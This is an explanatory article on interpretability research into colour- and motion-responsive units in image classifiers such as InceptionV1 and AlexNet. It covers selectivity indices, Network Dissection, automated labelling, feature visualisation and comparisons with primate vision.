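# Colour and motion units in convolutional image classifiers: how they are found, visualised and compared with perception

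## Units in an image classifier, and what counts as colour or motion in vision

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each name on a fixed list of objects. It is trained on photographs labelled with the correct names. The labels don't describe colours, edges or textures, but some of the quantities the network computes respond to these properties. One rises wherever the picture has a patch of a certain colour, another where two colours meet, and another along a curve with a particular tilt. These quantities are the network's units, which many papers call "neurons". Some researchers describe them in terms borrowed from perception because they resemble cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

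Most close studies of single units date from 2017 to 2022 and concern a few networks built between 2012 and 2014, chiefly AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1. Researchers usually collect photographs that activate a unit strongly, or generate an image that does so (feature visualisation), and then work out what the unit responds to. This is fairly tractable for colour, since the input contains colour values, but much harder for motion, because a classifier of still images receives one picture at a time. Judging a claim about either requires some knowledge of what the network computes and of what vision scientists mean by "colour" and "motion".

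### From pixel values to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of weights, one for each number in a small window of the image. The network multiplies each number in the window by its weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. It then shifts the window and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the image. The resulting map of responses is a channel, and "unit" here means one channel, that is, a single filter with its responses at every position. Finally, the network replaces every negative response with zero, a step called rectification.

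A 2×2-pixel filter is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the filter's weights at each pixel are −0.5 for red, +1 for green and −0.5 for blue, and its bias is zero. It covers three pixels of grass, each with red, green and blue values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one pixel of grey stone, with a value of 0.5 for all three colours.

- Each grass pixel contributes (−0.5 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.6) + (−0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35.
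- The stone pixel contributes −0.25 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.
- The response is 3 × 0.35 + 0 = 1.05.

Four pixels of red petal, each with values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, contribute −0.3 each, and rectification turns their sum of −1.2 into 0. A grey or white wall also gives 0 at any brightness, because the weights cancel when the three values are equal. This unit therefore responds to green but gives the same output for red and grey, so distinguishing them requires another unit with different weights. If the signs in the right-hand column of the filter are reversed, a uniform lawn gives 0, and the response is large only where green on the left meets something redder or bluer on the right.

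In a real network, training sets these weights, not a person. It adjusts them in small steps to make the final scores more accurate, and a unit keeps a preference for green only if that preference helps the network classify images.

The next layer applies the same operation to the channels below it. Each of its filters has a weight for every channel at every position in the window, so it combines the responses of earlier units, whereas the first layer's filters combine colours. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on reading a network's workings from its weights, describes each unit as a weighted sum of units in the previous layer, followed by rectification. Between some layers the network also pools responses. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood of a channel, which shrinks the map and makes the result less dependent on a pattern's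 exact position.

### The layers of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network set a new standard in that year's ImageNet competition, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is a 224 × 224 pixel picture with the mean colour value subtracted. The table lists the early layers by the names later studies use. The stride is the number of positions the window moves at each step.

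| Layer | Operation | Grid of positions | Channels | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 × 7 filters, stride 2 | 112 × 112 | 64 | 7 |
| pooling | largest of 3 × 3, stride 2 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 × 1 filters | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 × 3 filters | 56 × 56 | 192 | 19 |
| pooling | largest of 3 × 3, stride 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 27 |
| mixed3a | four parallel branches | 28 × 28 | 256 | up to 59 |
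| mixed3b | four parallel branches | 28 × 28 | 480 | up to 91 |

The five named layers have 1,056 units in total. In the "mixed" layers, filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 run side by side with a pooling branch, and the network stacks their outputs into one set of channels. Seven more mixed layers follow mixed3b. At the end, the network averages each of 1,024 channels over the remaining 7 × 7 grid, computes 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of these averages, and converts the scores into probabilities.

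The last column of the table needs some explanation. A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its response at one position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from the filter widths k and strides s of the layers up to that point:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. In InceptionV1, conv2d0 has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. The first pooling step adds 2 × 2, making 11, and the 1 × 1 filters of conv2d1 add nothing. The 3 × 3 filters of conv2d2 add 2 × 4, making 19. A second pooling step adds 8 and the 5 × 5 filters of mixed3a add 4 × 8, making 59. But only 32 of the 256 units in mixed3a belong to that 5 × 5 branch, and the 64 units in the 1 × 1 branch depend on a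 region at most 27 pixels wide. By the second layer after mixed3b, the formula gives 235 pixels, which is wider than the picture.

These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the nominal one. Central pixels have more influence because they have more routes through the layers to the unit. A coloured spot near the rim of a 59-pixel field may therefore leave the response almost unchanged, and an experimenter who put it there could wrongly conclude that the unit is insensitive to colour.

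### Colour

The human eye reduces the continuous spectrum of light to three numbers. The retina contains three types of cone, L, M and S (for long, middle and short wavelengths), whose absorption peaks lie at about 560, 530 and 425 nanometres, according to the review *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices*. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so almost any wavelength could produce a given signal in a single cone at a suitable intensity. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* draws the standard conclusion that later cells have to compare signals from different cone types to extract colour.

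Some cells in the retina signal the difference between L and M cone responses, and others signal the difference between the S response and the sum of L and M. These cells are called colour-opponent because one part of the colour range excites them and another inhibits them. The green filter in the example above also computes a difference, but it uses a camera's red, green and blue values, which are not cone responses.

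The two colour comparisons made in the retina are reddish against cyan and lavender against lime, according to Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016) in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, so the names red–green and blue–yellow don't fit them. Li, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals for color*, write that these signals account for which colours an observer can tell apart but not for how the colours look, which requires mixing the two. They imaged macaque cortex and found regions where cells begin to combine the signals in the ways theorists had predicted from perceptual experiments for red, green, yellow and blue.

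Even the claim that people perceive those four hues as opposing pairs is in doubt. In the 2025 experiments reported in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, observers described the afterimage of red as blue and that of green as purple or pink. The hues they chose were close to those that cone adaptation predicts. So calling a network unit "red–green opponent" doesn't establish which stage of biological vision it resembles, if any.

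Studies of colour also use the terms hue, saturation and luminance. Hue is the quality that distinguishes red, yellow and blue. Hues form a circle in which purple, which is absent from the rainbow, joins the two ends of the spectrum. Saturation is roughly a colour's distance from grey, though Bohon and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to measure it. Luminance is the physical counterpart of brightness. Colour names do not correspond to any single one of these quantities; orange and brown, for example, can share a hue but differ in luminance.

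People also have colour constancy: they see grass as green at both noon and sunset, though the light reaching the eye is quite different. The hand-worked filter lacks this stability. For the same grass and stone, halving the illumination on its patch lowers the response from 1.05 to 0.525, and doubling the red in the light lowers it to 0.35. One proposed biological mechanism for constancy is the double-opponent cell, which compares the colour at the centre of its receptive field with the colour around it. *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* explains that this could work because illumination usually changes slowly across a scene, while hue changes abruptly at the edges of objects. Comparing neighbouring regions therefore removes much of the illumination and keeps the edges.

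Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018) use a photographed banana to show how much perceived colour differs from pixel values. For each pixel, a vision scientist can calculate the cone responses, the opponent signals and roughly how that point of light would look under laboratory conditions. At the time of their review, nobody could predict from these values what colour the banana would appear to be.

### Motion

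Motion in vision has a direction and a speed. Experimenters often measure both with gratings, which are drifting patterns of stripes. The speed of a grating is its temporal frequency divided by its spatial frequency, as *Latent encoding of movement in primary visual cortex* sets out. If a grating has two stripes per degree of the visual field and eight stripes pass a point every second, it moves at four degrees per second.

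Another way to picture motion is to plot position against time. *Neural Mechanisms of Cortical Motion Computation Based on a Neuromorphic Sensory System* reports recordings of a dark bar that moved at 7, 17 and 23 centimetres per second. Each run traced a diagonal line on such a plot, with a slope that depended on the speed. A still picture is a cut through the plot at one instant, so it contains the bar's position but not the slope, and a bar moving left can produce the same picture as a bar moving right. Direction selectivity, a stronger response to movement one way than to the same movement reversed, therefore requires comparing at least two moments.

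Primates do not make that comparison at the first stages of vision. Tuning for direction and speed is absent from the retina and from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex, according to *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity*. It appears in the cortex, where three areas matter for comparisons with networks:

- V1, the primary visual cortex, has cells that respond to edges at particular orientations, some of them selective for direction of movement, and it is where the retina's two colour signals begin to mix.
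- V4, further along the visual pathway, has clusters of cells that prefer particular hues and mostly keep the preference when luminance changes.
- MT, also called V5, consists mostly of cells tuned for the direction and speed of movement.

MT is the usual reference point for motion. *Visual Pathways Serving Motion Detection in the Mammalian Brain* recounts early recordings by the neurobiologist Semir Zeki, in which many MT cells responded vigorously to a spot or line moving one way and not at all to the opposite movement, while only a few were sensitive to wavelength. But V1 also has cells tuned for direction and speed. *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores* suggests that MT adds sensitivity to the movement of a pattern as a whole. A cell with a small receptive field on a long moving edge can register only the part of the movement at right angles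 to the edge. MT cells help to resolve this difficulty, known as the aperture problem. "Responds to motion" can therefore mean responding to the local movement of an edge or, more demandingly, to the movement of a whole pattern.

### Four claims about a unit

Suppose a researcher finds that nearly all the photographs that activate a unit most strongly are green. The researcher might make at least four claims from this, and each needs evidence beyond the photographs.

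- Response: the unit's activity varies with green.
- Detection: the unit detects green, and not something that merely accompanies green.
- Use: later layers use the activity as information about green.
- Structure: the activity is organised as colour perception is.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have made similar distinctions about brains. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate three things: the information a state carries, the format of that information, and whether the system uses it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, offer measures for several of these relations.

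The response claim is easy to support because it requires only a demonstration that the unit's activity changes as the feature changes. Pohl and colleagues quantify this as sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), which is the information that the response r gives about the feature s divided by the total uncertainty about s. Sensitivity ranges from zero, when the response gives no information about the feature, to one, when the response determines the feature completely. Almost any unit that receives colour values will score above zero for some colour. Baker and colleagues point out that, on the loosest scientific usage, every non-constant function of the input counts as a representation of it.

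Most mistakes happen in detection. A unit that seems to respond to green may be responding to the texture of grass blades, which are often green. Suppose that, of 100 image patches, 45 show green grass, 5 show dry yellow grass, 5 show green paint, and 45 show neither grass nor green. A unit that responds to blades of any colour fires on 50 patches, 45 of them green. Its sensitivity to green is 0.53, which looks respectable. But the unit fires on every patch with blades and on none without them, whatever the patch's colour. Once the texture is known, the response adds no information about colour, so what Pohl and colleagues call the conditional sensitivity is zero.

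In their own example, if the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, a brain response to colour will be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Adding a variety of apple that is ripe while still green would separate the two. For the unit, the equivalent test uses green cloth, yellow lawns and recoloured photographs. Looking through more of the image collection will not help if green and grass always appear together in it. The unit could also need green and blades together, in which case "green detector" and "grass detector" are both wrong.

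Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors in InceptionV1. They generated images that excite the units, examined photographs that activate them strongly, drew artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see neighbouring units take over. They also read the weights into the units, traced the weights out of them, and rebuilt the detector with weights set by hand. Even so, they could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus might also excite the units. This is a real concern because the same network has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Units with several unrelated triggers are called polysemantic. A good score for one trigger does not reveal the others.

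Showing that a network uses a feature requires intervening on its activity. Baker and colleagues reject the common practice of treating a decoder's success as proof that the network relies on a feature. A decoder is a simple, separate program trained to read a feature off a layer's activity. For instance, an object's pose can be read from the middle layers of networks trained only to name categories, but this doesn't establish that naming depends on pose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a stricter test, proposed by Harding in 2023, in which removing the information about the feature from the activity should make the network perform worse on the task.

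For a green unit, the simplest such intervention is ablation, or silencing the unit and checking how the classifier's scores change. Accuracy should fall on images where green matters, such as those of Granny Smith apples, one of the thousand ImageNet classes. A general loss of accuracy would be weak evidence, because silencing any highly active unit can lower accuracy. Forcing the unit to respond over a grey patch should also shift the scores as real green would. Salzman and colleagues reported an experiment similar to this second test in monkeys in 1990. When they stimulated MT cells that preferred one direction of movement, the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues review other work in which damage to MT impaired motion perception specifically.

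The structure claim is about relations among many responses, so one unit is seldom enough to settle it. If it holds, colours that look alike should produce similar patterns of activity, the patterns for different hues should form a circle, and hue should remain readable when luminance or illumination changes. Bohon and colleagues looked for such structure in recordings from two monkeys that viewed 45 hues at each of three luminances. The recordings came from 300 cells in colour-preferring patches of V4 and 181 cells between the patches. For pairs of colours, the researchers compared the difference in the cells' responses with the distance in CIELUV, a colour space designed to make equal distances look equally different. The two measures were correlated in both groups of cells, more strongly in the colour-preferring patches. A classifier could also identify hue with high accuracy from the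 cells in those patches, whatever the luminance.

The same comparison is easy to run on a network, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Red, green and blue pixel values already place similar colours near one another, so a layer's match with perception means little unless it is better than that of the raw pixels. A good match also does not show that the network uses the layer's arrangement of colours. Baker and colleagues class this kind of similarity analysis with decoding, as a measure of what a system could use, so a layer might arrange colours as people do while later layers ignore the arrangement. None of these measurements addresses whether a system with such responses experiences anything.

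## Finding units that respond to colour

Closely studying each of the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's early layers would take too long, so researchers usually compute a score for every unit automatically and then examine the units that score highest. Several colour scores exist, based on different definitions, so the same network can appear to have many colour units or very few depending on the score used.

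### Taking the colour away

The simplest experiment is to turn an image grey and measure how much of the unit's response disappears. Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell built a colour selectivity index on this idea in 2018. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, give the formula as

CSI = 1 − Σ w′ⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The sums run over the image patches that activate the unit most strongly, typically the top 100. For each patch j, wⱼ is the unit's response divided by its largest response across the collection, and w′ⱼ is the same quantity for the grey version of the patch.

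Suppose a unit's three strongest patches produce responses of 10, 8 and 6 in colour, and 4, 2 and 0 in grey. Dividing by the maximum of 10 gives colour values that add up to 2.4 and grey values that add up to 0.6. The index is 1 − 0.6/2.4 = 0.75. (The division by the maximum cancels out, so the raw responses give the same answer: 1 − 6/24.)

An index of 0 means that the unit responds just as strongly without colour, and an index of 1 means that it doesn't respond at all without it. The green filter from the earlier example would score 1, because its weights cancel on any grey patch. A unit that responds to blades of grass of any colour would score close to 0, even if nearly all its strongest patches were green. The index can therefore distinguish a unit that detects green from one that detects grass, which the photographs alone can't do. But a unit that needs both green and blades would also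 score high, because it loses its response in grey, and the index doesn't show which colour matters.

*Planckian Jitter* (2022), a study of how training affects colour sensitivity, uses cutoffs based on Rafegas and Vanrell's analysis. It treats units above 0.25 as highly colour-selective and units below 0.1 as basically colour-blind. The upper cutoff is fairly generous, since a unit at 0.25 keeps three quarters of its response when the colour is removed. The index also misses units that respond to the absence of colour, such as those in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer. The patches that activate these units most are already nearly grey, so removing colour barely changes the units' response and they score as colour-blind, even though adding colour would suppress them.

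An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and Alexandre, 2017), calculated an index of the same name differently, so a cutoff for one index has no meaning for the other. The 2017 paper averaged up to 100 of a unit's strongest patches into a single picture, giving more weight to patches with stronger responses. The average keeps a colour that the patches share, but turns greyish if their colours differ. The index is the angle between the grey axis of a colour space and the main direction in which the colours of the average picture vary, divided by 90 degrees, so an angle of 45 degrees gives 0.5. Because this calculation doesn't alter any image, it can't distinguish a response to green from a response to grass. The grass-blade unit would have a green average picture and might well score as colour-selective.

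Rafegas and colleagues studied VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. They classed about 40% of the units in the first layer as colour-selective and 30% in the second. The share fell further with depth but was still around 20% in the deeper layers. One unit in the fourth layer, for example, responded to red mushrooms. Colour-selective units persist even though a network that classifies objects could in principle discard colour once it has detected shapes. The researchers take this as support for the idea that colour is important for recognising objects, though counting colour-selective units can't establish that later layers use their responses.

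Later work suggests that the number of colour units depends heavily on training. *Planckian Jitter* examines networks trained without labels to match differently altered copies of the same picture. The usual alterations include large random shifts of hue and conversion to grey, which reward a network for ignoring colour. Networks trained this way had far fewer colour-sensitive units in their last layer. On images 32 pixels across, they identified flower species less accurately than networks trained without colour alterations (30.0% against 36.5%), while networks trained with realistic changes of lighting reached 42.8%. The advantage disappeared on larger images, where the usual alterations gave about 93% and the realistic ones about 90%, possibly because shape and texture were enough to identify the flowers.

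In three standard classifiers, Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues connected the first block directly to the last, which generally raised both accuracy and colour selectivity. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) applies the grey comparison to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and reports a slightly smaller share of colour-selective units than is usual in object classifiers. The paper suggests this is because learning to read text in images turned some colour units into pattern units, but this remains a guess.

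### Showing nothing but colour

*Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, by Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, also begins by comparing responses to colour and grey images, but it uses whole collections of photographs instead of the patches that activate each unit most strongly. For each unit, they averaged the response over all positions and images, then subtracted the average for the grey versions. They took the absolute value of the difference, so a unit that responds more to grey also counts as colour-sensitive. They give detailed results for VGG-19 and report similar ones for AlexNet.

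Their cutoff for calling a unit colour-sensitive was two standard deviations of the differences within the unit's own layer. About 7.1% of the units in every layer passed it. The cutoff largely fixes this percentage in advance, because if the differences in a layer follow a bell curve around zero, about 5% of them will lie beyond two standard deviations, however small they all are. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the 20–40% in VGG-M. Nor does the steady percentage mean that colour matters equally at every depth, and the average size of the differences fell in deeper layers.

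Engilberge and colleagues then tested the units that passed to see which hues they responded to. They generated 100 images, each filled with a single fully saturated hue, in equal steps around the hue circle, and recorded every unit's response. Most of the resulting tuning curves, which plot response against hue, had only one or two peaks. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to yellow. Another, in the fully connected layer that follows, responded to red and green, and a third responded to nearly every hue except one.

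Some units that passed the grey comparison did not respond to any of the 100 images. The researchers presume that these units need shapes or textures, which a flat field of colour lacks. A search using only flat colours would miss them. The red-mushroom unit in VGG-M might be one of these, if it needs the mushroom as well as the red.

The photographs that most strongly activated the unit that responded to yellow all showed yellow buses, and its activity was more concentrated on particular object classes than that of most other units the researchers illustrated. Someone who saw only these photographs would probably call it a bus detector, while the hue test alone would suggest a yellow detector. Flat yellow is enough to activate the unit, but the two tests don't show how much a bus adds to its response.

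### Matching units to labelled pixels

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017), gives units names as well as scores. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe it in more detail. The method relies on Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes. Software also assigned every pixel one of eleven common colour names. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

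1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the unit's responses at every position.
2. Find the level that only 0.5% of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of responses to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels above that level. These pixels form the active region, M.
4. Compare M with the region L that carries a given label, adding up the pixels over all relevant photographs.

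The score is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The score for a unit and a concept is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled, divided by the number that are active, labelled or both. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit takes the label of the one with the highest score.

A threshold of 0.04 allows a surprisingly poor match. In a collection of one million pixels, 20,000 of them green, a unit might be active on 5,000 pixels (0.5% of the total), of which 1,000 are green. The union contains 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,000 = 24,000 pixels, so the score is 1,000/24,000, or about 0.042, and the unit is labelled "green". Yet 80% of its active region isn't green, and it is inactive on 95% of the green pixels. Chance alone would put only about 100 green pixels in the active region, so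 the unit evidently has some connection with green, but it would be a bad detector of it.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units in the original paper overlap with their concepts by no more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism by saying that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular unit detects green.

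The score is also biased against common colours. A unit's active region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers more than 12.5% of them, the score stays below 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, and the unit would not get the label even if its whole active region were that colour. A perfect detector of black or grey might therefore get no label if those colours are common enough in the photographs, while a perfect detector of a rare colour could score close to 1.

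In AlexNet, the number of colour units falls steeply with depth. The table counts the units whose descriptions human raters accepted as valid.

| Layer | All units | Colour units | Colour share | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 38% | 19 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 18% | 53 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 11% | 64 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 5% | 72 | 127 |
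| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 5% | 23 | 114 |

The first layer's share is close to the 40% in VGG-M, but the deep layers have about 5% instead of 20%. Differences between the networks may account for some of the gap, and the scoring probably does too. Network Dissection keeps only one label per unit, so a unit for yellow buses would be listed as an object unit if "bus" matched slightly better than "yellow". The grey comparison would count the same unit as colour-selective. Many conv5 units could therefore depend on colour even though few have colour labels.

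The choice of labels causes further errors. *Network Dissection* warns that a unit will score badly if its concept is missing from Broden. Such a unit may also get the wrong name. Researchers who later sorted the early units of InceptionV1 by hand found several misnamed units in mixed3b. Judging by the photographs that activated them, some units seemed to detect curves or boundaries, but they were labelled as objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. The best match for unit 372 was "cat", although the unit appears to detect left-oriented whiskers.

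Broden's colour labels are probably also inadequate for describing units that respond to colour boundaries. They name the colour of each pixel, and none of them marks a place where green meets red. A unit that responds to such edges has an active region with green on one side and red on the other. It might receive one of the two colour labels or neither, and either result would be misleading.

### Different scores for the same unit

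Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. Their study concerned object classes, but the measures work equally well for colour. Take a made-up set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show something green, and a unit with these scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
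| Precision: share of the 60 strongest images that are green | 54 / 60 | 0.90 |
| Mean-activity selectivity: difference between the mean responses to green and other images, divided by their sum | (2.0 − 0.5) / (2.0 + 0.5) | 0.60 |
| Informedness: share of green images above a threshold, plus share of others below it, minus 1 | 0.40 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.30 |
| Recall at perfect precision: share of green images that rank above every other image | 5 / 1,000 | 0.005 |

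All four scores are correct. Researchers have counted a unit as a detector if its precision is above 0.75, and this unit passes easily. But at the threshold used for informedness, which is the most favourable one, the unit misses 600 of the 1,000 green images and fires on 900 of the 9,000 others. More than two thirds of the images that activate it contain nothing green. Precision does not reflect these errors because it covers only the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly.

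Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in real units. They recorded 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet while the network processed 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly. Precision and mean-activity selectivity gave misleadingly high estimates. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, fired on many images of other classes, or both. They also checked some units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors, and these did poorly too. They concluded that such classifiers do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. The word "detector" is hard to defend for a unit that is usually wrong, though whether one agrees with their conclusion depends partly on how reliable a detector has to be.

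The colour index based on grey images has the same weakness as precision, because it also uses only the strongest responses. A unit that scores 0.75 may also respond more weakly to many kinds of grey pattern, and later layers receive those responses too. Someone who calls a unit a green detector should therefore report how often it misses green and how often it fires when green is absent.

### Labels that software proposes and tests

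Newer methods describe units in free text or with phrases from longer lists, and some also test their descriptions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a system that tests its descriptions with generated pictures. It first compares each unit's high responses with its median response and discards units without a clear preference. For each remaining unit, it crops the 20 images that activate it most strongly to the active region, then sorts the crops into groups, because a unit may have several unrelated triggers. CLIP then picks the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each group.

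To test a phrase, SIEVE gives it to an image generator and feeds the resulting pictures to the network. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit as strongly as the top 1% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit in the classifier ResNet-18, the images that activated it most strongly had suggested the phrases "small round whiskers" and "curly dense coat". The first phrase had an activation rate of 0.26 and the second 0.98, so SIEVE kept only the second. This kind of test might have shown that the "cat" label on the whisker unit was wrong, provided that some of the generated pictures showed cats without visible whiskers.

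On ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86%. The best competing method, CLIP-Dissect, reached 58%. DnD, a 2025 method in which language models write the descriptions, reached 51%, and Network Dissection 45%. Part of SIEVE's lead, however, comes from Ji and colleagues discarding the labels that score below the initial mean and averaging the rest. Four labels with rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% have a mean of 55%; without the lower two, the mean rises to 85%, though no label has improved. Without the verification step, SIEVE's rate was 73%, still higher than the others, but SIEVE had also set aside the units without a clear preference, which are presumably the hardest to label.

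The test also depends on the image generator. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite pictures, the generated images looked quite different from the real ones. SIEVE's rate was 75%, compared with 84% for ordinary scenes, and CLIP-Dissect's was 43%, compared with 57%.

It is unclear how well any of this works for colour. Ji and colleagues focus on the layer just before the class scores, where they expect concepts that people can understand, and regard the colours and textures of early layers as less informative. Most of the units that Network Dissection labels with colours are in those early layers. The activation rate also counts hits but not false alarms, so a unit that responds to any vivid colour would pass a test for "green", and one that responds only to yellow would pass a test for "yellow bus". An experimenter would also have to generate images of blue buses and yellow curtains to find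 out which part of "yellow bus" matters.

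## Generating an image that makes a unit respond

In feature visualisation, an experimenter starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds strongly. This can help when searching a collection of photographs can't show whether the unit responds to green or to grass because the two always appear together. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009. Studies of InceptionV1 generally use the version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published as *Feature Visualization* (2017).

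### The basic procedure

Unlike training, feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step as

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x

Here x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response, and η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. The last term is the gradient, which contains one number for each colour value of each pixel. Each number is how fast the response would rise if that value increased slightly.

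For the 2×2 green filter from the earlier example, the gradient at each pixel is the filter's weights, (−0.5, 1, −0.5). With η = 0.1, one step turns a mid-grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.45, 0.6, 0.45), which is slightly green. In deeper layers the gradient changes as the image does, and the process can stop at a local maximum, where no small change increases the response even though a very different image might.

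If a unit's weighted sum is well below zero, rectification sets its output to 0, and small changes to the image leave it at 0. The gradient is then zero, so the image never changes. Programs often avoid this by maximising the sum before rectification.

The experimenter must also choose whether f measures the response at one position or the average over the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses the channel average, which tends to fill the picture with copies of the pattern. Its appendix describes the results for early layers, where receptive fields are small, as tilings. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) prefer a single position in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, because a picture made for the whole channel can't show whether the response at one position depends on exactly where the pattern falls.

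The same procedure works for a class score. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the raw score gives better images than maximising the final probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise the probability is to lower the scores of competing classes.

### Where the noise comes from

Optimising an image solely to activate a unit produces fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate it strongly. Tuning the learning rate doesn't help. After many steps, some of what the unit normally detects appears, but the noise still dominates. The patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them.

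Nobody fully understands why the noise forms, but *Feature Visualization* attributes much of it to strides and pooling. In InceptionV1's first layer, windows 7 pixels wide move 2 pixels at a time. Away from the borders, pixels along a row therefore alternate between being in three windows and four, so in two dimensions each pixel is in 9, 12 or 16. Pixels in more windows affect the unit through more paths and tend to get larger gradients than their neighbours, so each step adds a faint checkerboard. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven still, because it passes the gradient back only through the largest response in each neighbourhood.

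*Probing the Probes* (2025) notes the same artefacts in images generated for whole directions in a layer's activity, and uses the 2017 remedies.

### Suppressing the noise

One remedy is to penalise fine detail. Instead of f(x), the program maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R measures an unwanted property of the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as many rarely active features. Penalising fine detail also discourages real edges, a serious drawback when studying units that respond to colour boundaries. A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving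 edges, reduces this problem.

Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step also reduces noise considerably. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's windows loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, whereas a curve or a patch of colour still works.

A third approach uses a learned prior, which is a model of what real images look like. For example, the program might search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. This gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of a picture reflect the unit and which reflect the generator. If the generator nearly always draws grass as green, the picture for a unit that responds to blades of any colour could still be green.

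The 2017 method relies mainly on changing how the program represents the image. As *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains, any differentiable mapping from parameters to pixels will work, but the choice affects the resulting picture. *Feature Visualization* describes the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation), from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Because natural images have most of their energy in the broad waves, the program scales these up relative to the fine ones. In ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021), an adaptation of the published code, a wave spanning a 128-pixel picture gets a scale 64 times that of one repeating every two pixels. A given change in the parameters therefore alters broad patterns much more than fine ones. Fine detail, including edges, can still develop if the gradient consistently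 favours it.

This kind of rescaling, called preconditioning, does not move the maxima but can change which one the program reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same maximum. But preconditioning reduces fine noise even when used alone, which suggests that it also leads the search to different images.

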